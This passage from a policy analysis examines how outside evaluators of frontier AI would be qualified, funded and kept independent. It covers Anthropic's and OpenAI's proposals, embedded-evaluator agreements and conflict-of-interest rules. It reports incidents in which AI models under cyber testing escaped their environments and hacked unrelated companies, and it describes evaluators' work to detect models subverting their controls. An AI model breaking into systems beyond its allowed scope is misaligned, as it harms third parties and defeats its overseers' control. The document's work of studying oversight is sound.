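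Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover more than either company proposes, including the theft of user data and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want an audit's findings to expire automatically when important assumptions behind them no longer hold, because a developer can change a model within days of a test.

The "auditor of auditors" would be a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse. The government would have the final say over its standards, and it could hold bad auditors to account, for instance by revoking their accreditation. Like the backcheckers in Gujarat, it would need to examine the underlying evidence, in this case test records and other evidence behind the auditors' reports, because otherwise it would mostly be checking paperwork.

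Such a body could still leave companies free to choose and pay their own auditors, as it has in accounting. Brundage and colleagues therefore also propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and industry, and standard terms of engagement to prevent evaluator shopping. They say that other ways of paying auditors should be "urgently explored". To make audits more common, they want governments to require them when buying AI systems and to clarify how insurance covers AI risks. These measures would give developers a reason to be audited if they want government contracts or affordable insurance, but would put little pressure on a company that could do without both.

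### How the packages compare

In the table, "required" means the proposal makes a remedy a condition of the scheme, and "suggested" means it only recommends the remedy or offers it as an option.

| Remedy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification of evaluators | Required; licensing suggested | Required for technical assessments, through CAISI certification | Expertise required; accreditation programme suggested |
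| Conflict-of-interest rules | Certified independence required; specific disclosures and cooling-off periods suggested | Absent | Required, including cooling-off periods |
| Pooled funding | Suggested | Absent; government grants for new assessors | Suggested only as a search for other payment models |
| Safeguards against evaluator shopping | Suggested: ratings and random assignment | Absent | Required: standard terms of engagement |

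Both companies would require evaluators to be qualified in some way, but neither would require changing who chooses and pays them, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Anthropic does list pooled funding and random assignment among its options, and says it is more confident about some parts of the framework than others. With so few evaluators available, a firm rule on random assignment might be unworkable for now.

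The table slightly undersells OpenAI's plan. A government tester does not need a fee from the developer, and a developer required to submit to CAISI could not choose a more lenient tester. OpenAI's plan therefore addresses both problems in the test before release, but not in the annual audit. Anthropic also wants the government to build this capacity, and says it could eventually replace private evaluators altogether.

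### Evaluators inside the companies

These proposals would all need lawmakers to act. The companies moved faster on their own after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

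The case for embedding evaluators is that the usual tests come too late and cover too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before releasing them. Others depend on how the company monitors its models and responds when something looks wrong, which an outsider can't learn by questioning the model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, but the argument does not depend on who does the evaluating.

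On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, but not Microsoft. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders may see and investigate. Google and Meta had already given METR access to internal models in its pilot early in the year.

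### Who got in at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story that NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

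Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. One of its sources said Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. The final terms go well beyond what Anthropic's June framework would require by law, since the framework would give evaluators documents, models and answers to questions, but no place to work on-site.

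Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. According to NDTV, this tier includes SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and far more access. Anthropic could truthfully call work in any tier "independent evaluation", so readers would need to know the tier to judge how much weight to give a clean report.

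Funding also varies. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own money, but it is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for work led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Under Anthropic's stated criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fee but, like Enron's auditor, it would have to criticise a company with which it does other business.

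Six researchers may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs disputes Anthropic's comparison of embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. He says banks get whole teams of examiners who draw on decades of established practice, while six researchers would spend most of their time trying to keep up with the documents.

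METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some support to this worry. Three researchers had six days on site and so much material to review that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

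### Who got in at OpenAI

OpenAI set out its own expectations for outside assessors on 22 September, listing four areas to examine and seven principles to follow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that these include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, which criminals could exploit, but is harder to justify for a finding that a company's risk assessment was wrong.

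On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, has published the most detailed terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, to review how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar faults. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected Transluce's conclusions.

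Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, since dangers that arise before release are one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

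Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them during training, testing and internal use, and will examine whether someone reading the models' reasoning would notice. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

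METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this access is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and the description of that role supports him. He also cites a report that Goodfire had turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion.

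Critics quickly compared these arrangements with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would discourage most people with something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

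Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, went further and argued that an investigation is not truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what assessors examine. That standard would rule out nearly every evaluation so far, including METR's at Anthropic, where some material remains closed. It seems fairer to say that OpenAI has allowed useful but limited investigations that fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI now presents them as support for its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

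OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* improves on the June blueprint in one respect by including protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, neither of which the company had asked Congress to require.

### What the proposers stand to gain

Anthropic would have to change relatively little to comply with the evaluation rules it proposes. It issued risk reports in February and August 2026, and METR has reviewed several of its reports. A law would cost rivals more if they do less testing now, and would stop them from gaining an advantage by skipping it. But some of Anthropic's proposals run against its commercial interest. It would let courts or an agency keep its models off the market, and it says compliance should not protect a developer from lawsuits.

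Under its blueprint, OpenAI would keep control over releases, and a single set of national rules would replace differing state laws. Any company that operates across the country might want uniform rules, but OpenAI has particular reason to be wary of state governments. California sued it in November, and the attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. The blueprint might not have prevented that suit. OpenAI is not simply asking for protection, since it also rejects blanket legal immunity for developers.

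Evaluators also have an interest in these proposals. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, six of whom work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, and all three organisations are now assessing OpenAI from the inside or preparing to. Other authors work at UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products, and at the AI Underwriting Company, whose business is insurance. Compulsory audits, accreditation and clearer insurance rules would bring such organisations work, and accreditation might also protect established evaluators from new competitors. METR charges no fees, so it stands to gain access and influence more than income. Brundage and colleagues state that authors do not necessarily endorse every claim and do not speak for their employers.

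Evaluators also published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. The rule would exclude Accenture from its work at Anthropic and reduce competition for specialists like those who published the letter. It is still sensible, because an evaluator that wants to keep another contract with the company has a reason to be lenient, even if the evaluation itself is unpaid.

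## What would make an evaluator qualified, and who would decide?

Anthropic and OpenAI both want the law to require qualified evaluators, but neither has explained in detail what those evaluators would need to be able to do. Brundage and colleagues give more detail, and an international network of governments has published guidance on testing methods. In several accidents in 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Together, the proposals, the guidance, and the accidents suggest four requirements: technical skill in the relevant risk, sound methods, good security, and an organisation that takes responsibility for its work.

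### What an evaluator would need to be good at

Brundage and colleagues think every auditor needs deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialist knowledge for particular risks. Someone testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon has to know which steps are hard, or the test may only measure textbook knowledge. But a biologist may not know how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. Few organisations could qualify in every area, so Brundage and colleagues expect subcontracting to be common for some time. A lead auditor would coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. For instance, a large professional services firm might form a consortium with a small organisation that specialises in AI.

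The most detailed public guidance on sound methods is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators to decide first what they want to learn, define the ability they are measuring, and explain why the chosen questions measure it. It also advises them to check that the questions are hard enough to distinguish between strong models, and that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. If another AI model marks the answers, people should also mark a sample and compare the results. Evaluators who adjust their prompts to improve a model's performance should record every change so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

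An evaluator could follow all of this advice and still be unqualified for much of the work on frontier models. The guidance covers only automatically scored tests that somebody else has already designed. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and studies of whether a model makes people better at dangerous tasks. It also leaves most of the problems specific to testing AI agents to other documents, and does not explain how to interpret results. It therefore does not cover much of what METR and Apollo Research do.

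Anthropic proposes that evaluators match their security measures to the sensitivity of their access and the damage a breach could do. An evaluator that questions a finished model through an ordinary account would need few precautions, but one that works with a version whose safeguards are switched off would need more, because criminals would want to get hold of that version. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors use monitored devices or work on the developer's premises, and that those who mishandle confidential material face professional sanctions.

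The last requirement concerns how the organisation is run. Brundage and colleagues would accredit organisations partly on their quality management systems, the routines a firm uses to check its own work. They want auditors to record their methods well enough for another auditor to repeat them, and they suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. The evaluator would also have to be independent of the developer, though independence does not guarantee competence.

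### The Irregular incidents

Before July 2026, Irregular would probably have met most definitions of a qualified evaluator. It specialised in testing how well AI models can hack, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all used it. But some of its tests mistakenly gave models internet access, and the models broke into the systems of unrelated companies.

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing old test records. It found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April, before Irregular had discovered the problem. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the cause was a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access that neither company had known about. Anthropic wrote that both companies could have done more to prevent the incidents, and that it would approach the fixes "as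 if the responsibility were ours alone". OpenAI (2026) attributed its own case to a misconfiguration in the testing environment.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributed one design mistake to "human oversight". It also said that such incidents had occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, and that Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. Short deadlines make careful checking harder, though they don't excuse the mistake, and certifying the evaluator would not give it more time.

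Google was the last of the four developers to go public. In September, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies during testing. Irregular had told all four developers in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*), but the public found out in stages. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had not thought the incidents warranted disclosure because they had not harmed the companies.

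The mistake seems to have been fairly elementary. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called keeping models off the internet during tests a matter of "basic control measures". The head of Gray Swan, another testing firm, was more sympathetic and thought the field probably needed new best practices. Both may be right, since a basic precaution matters more as models get better at hacking. A qualification scheme that looked only at staff credentials would probably have passed Irregular, but an inspector who asked to see how it confirmed, before each test, that the model was cut off from the internet might have failed it.

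The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular's own report omitted the number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that an outside reader could not check anything in it. Irregular said it had waited to publish until its customers had made their own statements, "out of respect for their respective processes". Waiting for clients is awkward for an organisation whose job is to inform the public about them.

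The UK AI Security Institute also had an accident that summer. It had deliberately given models internet access during a hacking test, and some of them acted outside the limits it intended. The institute acknowledged that it had not explicitly told the models how they could use the internet, and that this may have contributed. Both testers made mistakes, but the institute gave outsiders much more information to judge it by. Its report named the models, counted and described the incidents, gave the times they were detected, and promised an independent review.

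A standard for evaluators could require them to report their own failures in this way. Anthropic proposes requiring developers, but not evaluators, to report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days. Its definition of a critical incident covers stolen models, catastrophic harm, deaths and injuries from loss of control, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways, so the Irregular incidents probably would not have counted.

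### Six routes to qualification

Certification confirms that an evaluator meets a standard. Accreditation is an authorised body's recognition that the evaluator is competent, and licensing makes it illegal to do the work without permission. People use "certification" and "accreditation" rather loosely.

The simplest route is a published standard. Experts write down good practice, evaluators say that they follow it, and readers decide whether to believe them. The international network's guidance works this way, as does AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. AEF-1 covers matters such as the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, and any limits on access or publication. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends it as a baseline for agreements between evaluators and developers. Published standards are quick and cheap, but an evaluator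 that ignores one risks only its reputation. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent watchdogs that would report on the quality of audits at least every quarter.

A developer can also require evaluators to meet a standard before they get access. After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it published in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This was a sensible precaution, but it means Anthropic largely decides who is qualified to test its models.

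OpenAI prefers certification by CAISI, which Congress would first make permanent and fund. CAISI would then write standards for technical assessments and certify the organisations that meet them. OpenAI acknowledges that policymakers have no reliable way to measure recursive self-improvement, which would be the assessors' first priority. CAISI would have to develop those measurements before it could judge how well an assessor makes them.

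Brundage and colleagues propose that the evaluation field set up its own accreditation programme, with tiers and specialties. The lowest tier would establish that a person understands AI systems, auditing methods and professional ethics. Further endorsements might cover capability testing, alignment, cyber security or biosecurity. Developers and regulators would learn more from an endorsement in one specialty than from a general certificate. Organisations could earn accreditation through their qualified staff and their quality management. People without accreditation could still take on limited tasks, such as technical analysis. Governments could insist on accredited organisations in certain situations, such as when they buy AI systems.

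Licensing would be the strictest option. Anthropic suggests that governments explore it, but an agency would struggle to write licensing rules, examine applicants and hear appeals before the framework's six-month deadline for engaging an evaluator. The first evaluators would probably have to work under a looser arrangement.

Anthropic's framework also allows for case-by-case review, in which an agency checks each evaluator's qualifications when it reads the evaluator's report. This could start almost immediately and would suit a field with so few organisations. However, a developer might learn that its evaluator was unqualified only after the work was finished. The agency would also know the evaluator's conclusions before judging its competence, so it might be tempted to find fault with an evaluator whose conclusions it disliked. Published criteria would make this harder. Governments could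 begin with case-by-case review and introduce accreditation or licences later, once they had seen enough evaluations to know what good work looks like.

### How an evaluator would lose its status

Under Anthropic's framework, the penalty for using an unqualified evaluator falls on the developer. The evaluator would lose business and, under a licensing system, perhaps its licence, though Anthropic sets out no procedure for this. OpenAI says CAISI should certify assessors but likewise doesn't say how it would withdraw a certificate.

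Brundage and colleagues describe an "auditor of auditors" that would inspect audits and investigate failures. It could revoke accreditation, impose fines, or refer serious violations for enforcement. It could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and having it repeat the work. If the two auditors disagreed, the body would still have to find out why, because competent testers can get different results from the same model.

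In Gujarat and New York, officials could already revoke an inspector's certificate or licence, but lenient inspections continued. Revoking an evaluator's qualification would be even harder in AI. If only two or three organisations can test for a particular danger, disqualifying one may leave developers with nobody suitable to hire. Smaller penalties would be easier to impose. A body that issues specialty endorsements could withdraw one of them, or let an organisation work only as a subcontractor until it had fixed the problem.

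The body that awards the certificates would also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues would reserve significant representation on its board for people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. To prevent any one government from capturing it, they suggest that several governments could appoint and remove board members. They also want its funding to come from diverse sources. Under OpenAI's proposal, the director of CAISI would report to the Secretary of Commerce or another senior Cabinet-level official. That makes it clear who is responsible, but leaves CAISI more exposed to politics.

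### Would a high bar leave enough evaluators?

Each extra requirement would rule out some of the few hundred people who do this work. Strict security is expensive, and small non-profits and university groups would find it hardest to afford. Lawsuits are another deterrent, since a company could sue over an honest finding that hurt its share price. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors, who have far less money than developers, may refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They recommend a safe harbour, which would give limited legal protection to auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. They also warn against drafting it so broadly that neither developer nor auditor is liable when something goes wrong.

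OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend public funding for organisations that are trying to become evaluators. OpenAI wants CAISI to give grants and other support to young assessment organisations, academic centres and technical institutes. This funding could help with the cost of security, but training people takes longer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to recruit academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills and might welcome the extra income. This is probably the quickest way to enlarge the pool of evaluators.

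Consortia would help too, because a specialist in biological weapons could contribute to an audit without learning the rest of the job. A new evaluator could also start with provisional status, handling less sensitive tests or working under an accredited lead for a fixed period before a full inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar, reserving limited roles for people without accreditation. The provisional period would need a firm end date, since a regulator short of evaluators would be tempted to keep extending it.

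A low bar would also cause problems. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors will cut corners if a law demands more audits than competent people can perform. As New York's garages showed, adding inspectors can make inspections more lenient. It would be better to phase in the requirements as the number of qualified evaluators grows, starting with the developers whose models are most dangerous.

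### Who would write the standards?

Standards for AI testing can go out of date within months, because tests become too easy, models gain new abilities, and precautions that were adequate for last year's models may fail. Detailed rules also encourage auditors and developers to satisfy the rules instead of reducing the danger. Brundage and colleagues suggest fixing the goals of an audit while letting the methods change. For example, a law might require evaluators to keep models contained during tests and let a technical body decide how. Their rule that audit findings should expire would also suit evaluators' certificates.

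However, a body that constantly revises its standards is constantly open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology. In a provision-by-provision review of OpenAI's blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that an American agency generally can't rewrite binding rules without consulting the public and giving reasons. These requirements slow the agency down, but they also protect against this kind of capture.

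AI developers currently know the most. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, and developers would supply some of the measurements. Khan argues that whoever defines such a measure decides what counts as dangerous, and that a neutral law based on the industry's benchmarks would in effect be the industry's law. The aftermath of the Irregular incidents gives this concern some support. Irregular is writing a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations safely, and OpenAI plans to take part. Both companies know better than most what went wrong, but they would also benefit from a standard that they can easily meet and that makes their past conduct look reasonable.

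Standards would be worse if developers and established evaluators had no part in writing them, since few other people have run these tests. Khan would let them contribute on three conditions: CAISI publishes its methods, independent experts validate those methods, and CAISI has the final say over the text. These conditions seem about right, provided CAISI employs enough experts to recognise when industry advice is self-serving.

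Even a good standard can give false assurance. Gujarat's auditors were certified and still reported many polluting plants as clean. Readers may also assume a certificate covers more than it does, for example that a firm qualified to run automated tests is also qualified to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Certifying bodies could reduce this risk by stating which kinds of work a certificate covers, when it expires, and whether anyone has recently rechecked the evaluator's work. Qualification is still worth having because it can exclude incompetent evaluators, but it is much less useful against competent ones who have a reason to be lenient.

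### Should the government do the testing itself?

All of this would take years to build, and Khan asks whether the United States needs a certified private market at all, given that it has only about five frontier developers. OpenAI's plan resembles FedRAMP, the federal programme in which accredited private assessors examine companies that want to sell cloud services to the government. FedRAMP uses private assessors because officials could not do all the work themselves. Five AI developers would create far less work, because if each published a risk report every six months, as Anthropic proposes, a government agency would have about ten reports a year to review, as well as the tests of new models.

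Khan thinks government testing might be quicker to set up, because the government wouldn't first have to spend years deciding which private firms to certify. It might also be easier to keep independent, because the developer wouldn't be paying the tester. Government testers could also use classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers, which private evaluators rarely see.

The workload could grow, though, because developers release new versions often and the models they use only internally would need testing too. Khan accepts that this might eventually justify a mixture of public and private testing. The government also lacks much of what it would need, including access to models, up-to-date methods and experienced staff. It could acquire these, but CAISI would have to develop several new functions at once, all of which would need the same few experts.

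CAISI would also be short of money. A draft bill in the House of Representatives implies funding of roughly $100 million a year. Khan thinks the shortage would be less of a problem for computing, since testing a model is cheap compared with training one, than for secure facilities and for staff whom AI companies also want to hire. OpenAI suggests special hiring powers that would let CAISI recruit quickly and offer competitive pay, but Khan doubts these would close the gap with industry salaries. Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the developers, so CAISI would also need rules about former employers. Private evaluators have the same difficulties, but a non-profit can at least set its own salaries.

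Political pressure may be the strongest objection. President Trump recently said that AI development can't slow down because "whoever wins AI, wins!", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*. An official in his administration would need some courage to report that a leading American model was too dangerous to release. A president could also pressure the testers to find fault with a company he disliked. Anthropic proposes that regulators hold equally capable models to the same standards and that developers be allowed to challenge penalties in court. Those safeguards would help a developer that the government treated unfairly, but they would do little for the public if the government went easy on every developer.

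Anthropic nevertheless says that a government agency would ideally be able to do the whole job, including judging how much overall risk a developer's models pose, either alongside private evaluators or in their place. OpenAI wants the government to test models before release but objects to relying on "a single institutional gatekeeper". That objection has some force, because if CAISI were the only tester and got something wrong, through incompetence or political interference, nobody else would be in a position to notice.

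Governments could decide who is qualified separately for each kind of test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four arrangements for developing tests: the government does it alone, works with contractors, gives grants to outside organisations, or leaves it to the AI companies. It also offers nine criteria for judging who is capable of developing a given test and who is suitable. The paper is about developing tests, but the job of running them could be divided in a similar way. The government would run tests that depend on classified knowledge of weapons. Private evaluators could investigate deception or review risk reports, where several independent opinions are more useful than one.

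This division would also make it easier to qualify private evaluators. An agency that runs its own tests employs people who can tell good work from bad, and it could repeat some of the private evaluators' tests to check their results. The United States would need to build up some testing capacity at CAISI even if private evaluators ran most of the tests.

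## Which conflicts of interest would evaluators disclose, and would disclosure help?

A competent evaluator may still have a tie to a developer that gives it a reason to be lenient. Academic researchers have long declared such conflicts of interest when they publish. *Audit Cards* (2025) notes that auditors' independence remains a common concern in AI. Most plans for outside testing would require some disclosure, but they differ over which ties count, who should be told about them, and which ties should disqualify an evaluator.

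### Which ties could bias an evaluator?

The fee is the most obvious conflict of interest, and its share of the evaluator's income matters more than its size. A large consultancy can absorb the loss of a $600,000 contract, but a firm of ten people might have to lay off half its staff. Consulting creates another conflict, because an evaluator that tests safeguards it advised the developer on is partly assessing its own work.

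An evaluator and a company normally agree a fee before the work starts, but the value of shares keeps changing with the company's fortunes, so an evaluator who holds them could lose a lot of money if a finding delayed a release. Shares in a rival create the opposite incentive. Someone who left Anthropic with Anthropic shares might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, and a rule that covered only ties to the company under test would miss this. Board seats are probably rarer but more serious, since directors have a legal duty to look after the company's interests.

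A tester who used to work for the developer may feel loyal to old colleagues, or may have built the safeguard she now has to test. A tester who hopes to work there next has a reason to please the developer. This is probably the hardest tie to disclose, because there is no record of it until somebody makes an offer. Organisations can be in the same position, and a disclosure form limited to fees and shares would have missed OpenAI's reported offer to buy Goodfire.

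Free access and computing credits are easy to overlook because no money changes hands. METR works without a fee, as does Transluce in its OpenAI pilot, but both have disclosed the free computing they receive. A less careful evaluator could mislead readers by calling its work "unpaid" without mentioning this support.

Personal ties are the hardest to define. The field is small, and many evaluators have studied, worked or lived with people at the developers. A rule that covered spouses and close relatives would be workable, but extending it to every friend and former colleague would disqualify nearly everybody.

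*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds political and ideological conflicts to the list. An evaluator whose donors expect AI to end in catastrophe may read ambiguous evidence differently from one whose donors want faster progress. But few people would call a belief a conflict of interest, and a rule requiring evaluators to declare their opinions could easily be used to exclude critics.

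### What would each set of rules require?

Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator is independent if it has no financial interest in the developer and the individuals who conduct the review have no major conflicts. Evaluators would have to certify their independence from AI developers to qualify or get a licence. Anthropic says the certification may include information about funding, pay, equity, board seats and employment, but does not say whether the public would see any of it.

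Anthropic does not define "financial interest" either. The phrase presumably means shares and similar stakes rather than fees, because the framework also offers pooled funding as an optional safeguard, which would be largely redundant if it had already banned fees from developers.

Under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, evaluators must disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence, and must not accept pay that depends on the result. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped write the standard and has adopted it. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes nothing from others. It states in every public report whether it received funding, and discloses other conflicts relevant to the assessment. It doesn't let developers control its work financially or organisationally. Developers can review its reports before publication and point out confidential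 business information, but they can't remove results because they are unfavourable.

These practices cover the reports that SecureBio writes for the public. Its current review for Anthropic falls in the lowest access tier, where Anthropic must approve publication. If no review appeared, outsiders could not tell whether SecureBio had nothing to add or Anthropic had refused permission. A disclosure should therefore include limits on publication as well as the fee.

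Brundage and colleagues go further than either. As well as cooling-off periods, they want public registers of conflicts and limits on the other services an auditor can sell to the company. They write that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in a company they assess, but a footnote would require only the lead auditor to give up direct equity. Other team members could keep theirs if they disclosed it.

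The rules would be stricter at higher levels of assurance. At AAL-1, the level of the best current work, auditors would make standard disclosures. At AAL-2, they would also observe cooling-off periods, spread their income across more clients, and disclose the terms of the engagement. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

Evaluators may find it hard to spread their income across enough clients. Ethical codes for accountants typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator that divided its work equally among five frontier developers would get 20 per cent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, and note that evaluators could take on clients outside frontier AI. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to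 $600,000. At the upper figure, a firm would need at least $4 million a year in fees to keep a single audit within a 15 per cent limit.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that an evaluator's access agreement could also require it to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts. The paper recommends rotating evaluators for a different reason, which is that those who keep returning to the same company can grow too comfortable with its staff even if they have no ties to disclose. When a contract sets the disclosure rules, the developer may be the only one to see the answers. OpenAI may already screen Transluce's staff for conflicts. Such screening protects OpenAI from an evaluator with ties to a rival, but it helps the public only if somebody publishes the results.

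### A worked example

Suppose a firm called Larch tests models for a developer called Northfield. Larch earned $3 million last year, $1.8 million of it from Northfield. Larch's founder used to work at Northfield and still owns $2 million of its shares. Five months ago, Larch hired an engineer from the Northfield team that built the safeguards Larch is about to test.

| Tie | Anthropic's framework | AEF-1, with SecureBio's practice as a guide | Brundage and colleagues |
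|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield provides 60% of Larch's income | Probably allowed; Larch may have to report it to qualify | Larch discloses the payment and its dependence on Northfield | Far above the usual limits; Larch finds other clients or publicly justifies an exception |
| The founder owns Northfield shares | A major conflict if she takes part in the review; unclear if she only runs the firm | Larch discloses the shares | She can't lead the audit unless she sells; in any lesser role she discloses them |
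| The engineer recently left Northfield | Larch may have to report her past job; a cooling-off period is optional | Larch discloses her past job | She waits out a cooling-off period or takes a narrow technical role, which Larch explains |

Anthropic's wording does not clearly cover the founder's shares. Larch itself owns no part of Northfield, and the rule about individuals covers only those who conduct the review. If the founder stayed out of the testing, Larch could argue that it complied. She would still set the testers' pay and decide whether to bid for Northfield's next contract, and she would lose $200,000 if Northfield's value fell by 10 per cent.

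The detail in a disclosure matters as much as the duty to make one. Larch could write that it "received funding from Northfield" and that "some staff have previous affiliations with the company". Both statements would be true, but too vague for readers to judge how serious the conflicts were. A useful disclosure would give Northfield's share of Larch's income, the rough value of the founder's shares and the decisions she took no part in. It would also state whether the engineer had tested her own work, and whether Northfield had supplied free computing or could hold back any of the findings.

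Readers also need to know enough about the test to guess where a bias might show. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department, ISED, advises evaluators to state explicitly what they are testing for, so that readers can judge whether the design, metrics and data suit that aim. If Larch had tested Northfield's safeguards only against easy attacks, a reader who knew about the attacks and the money would have good reason to ask for a second opinion.

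### FrontierMath: a disclosure that came late

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25 per cent. The public learned only around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

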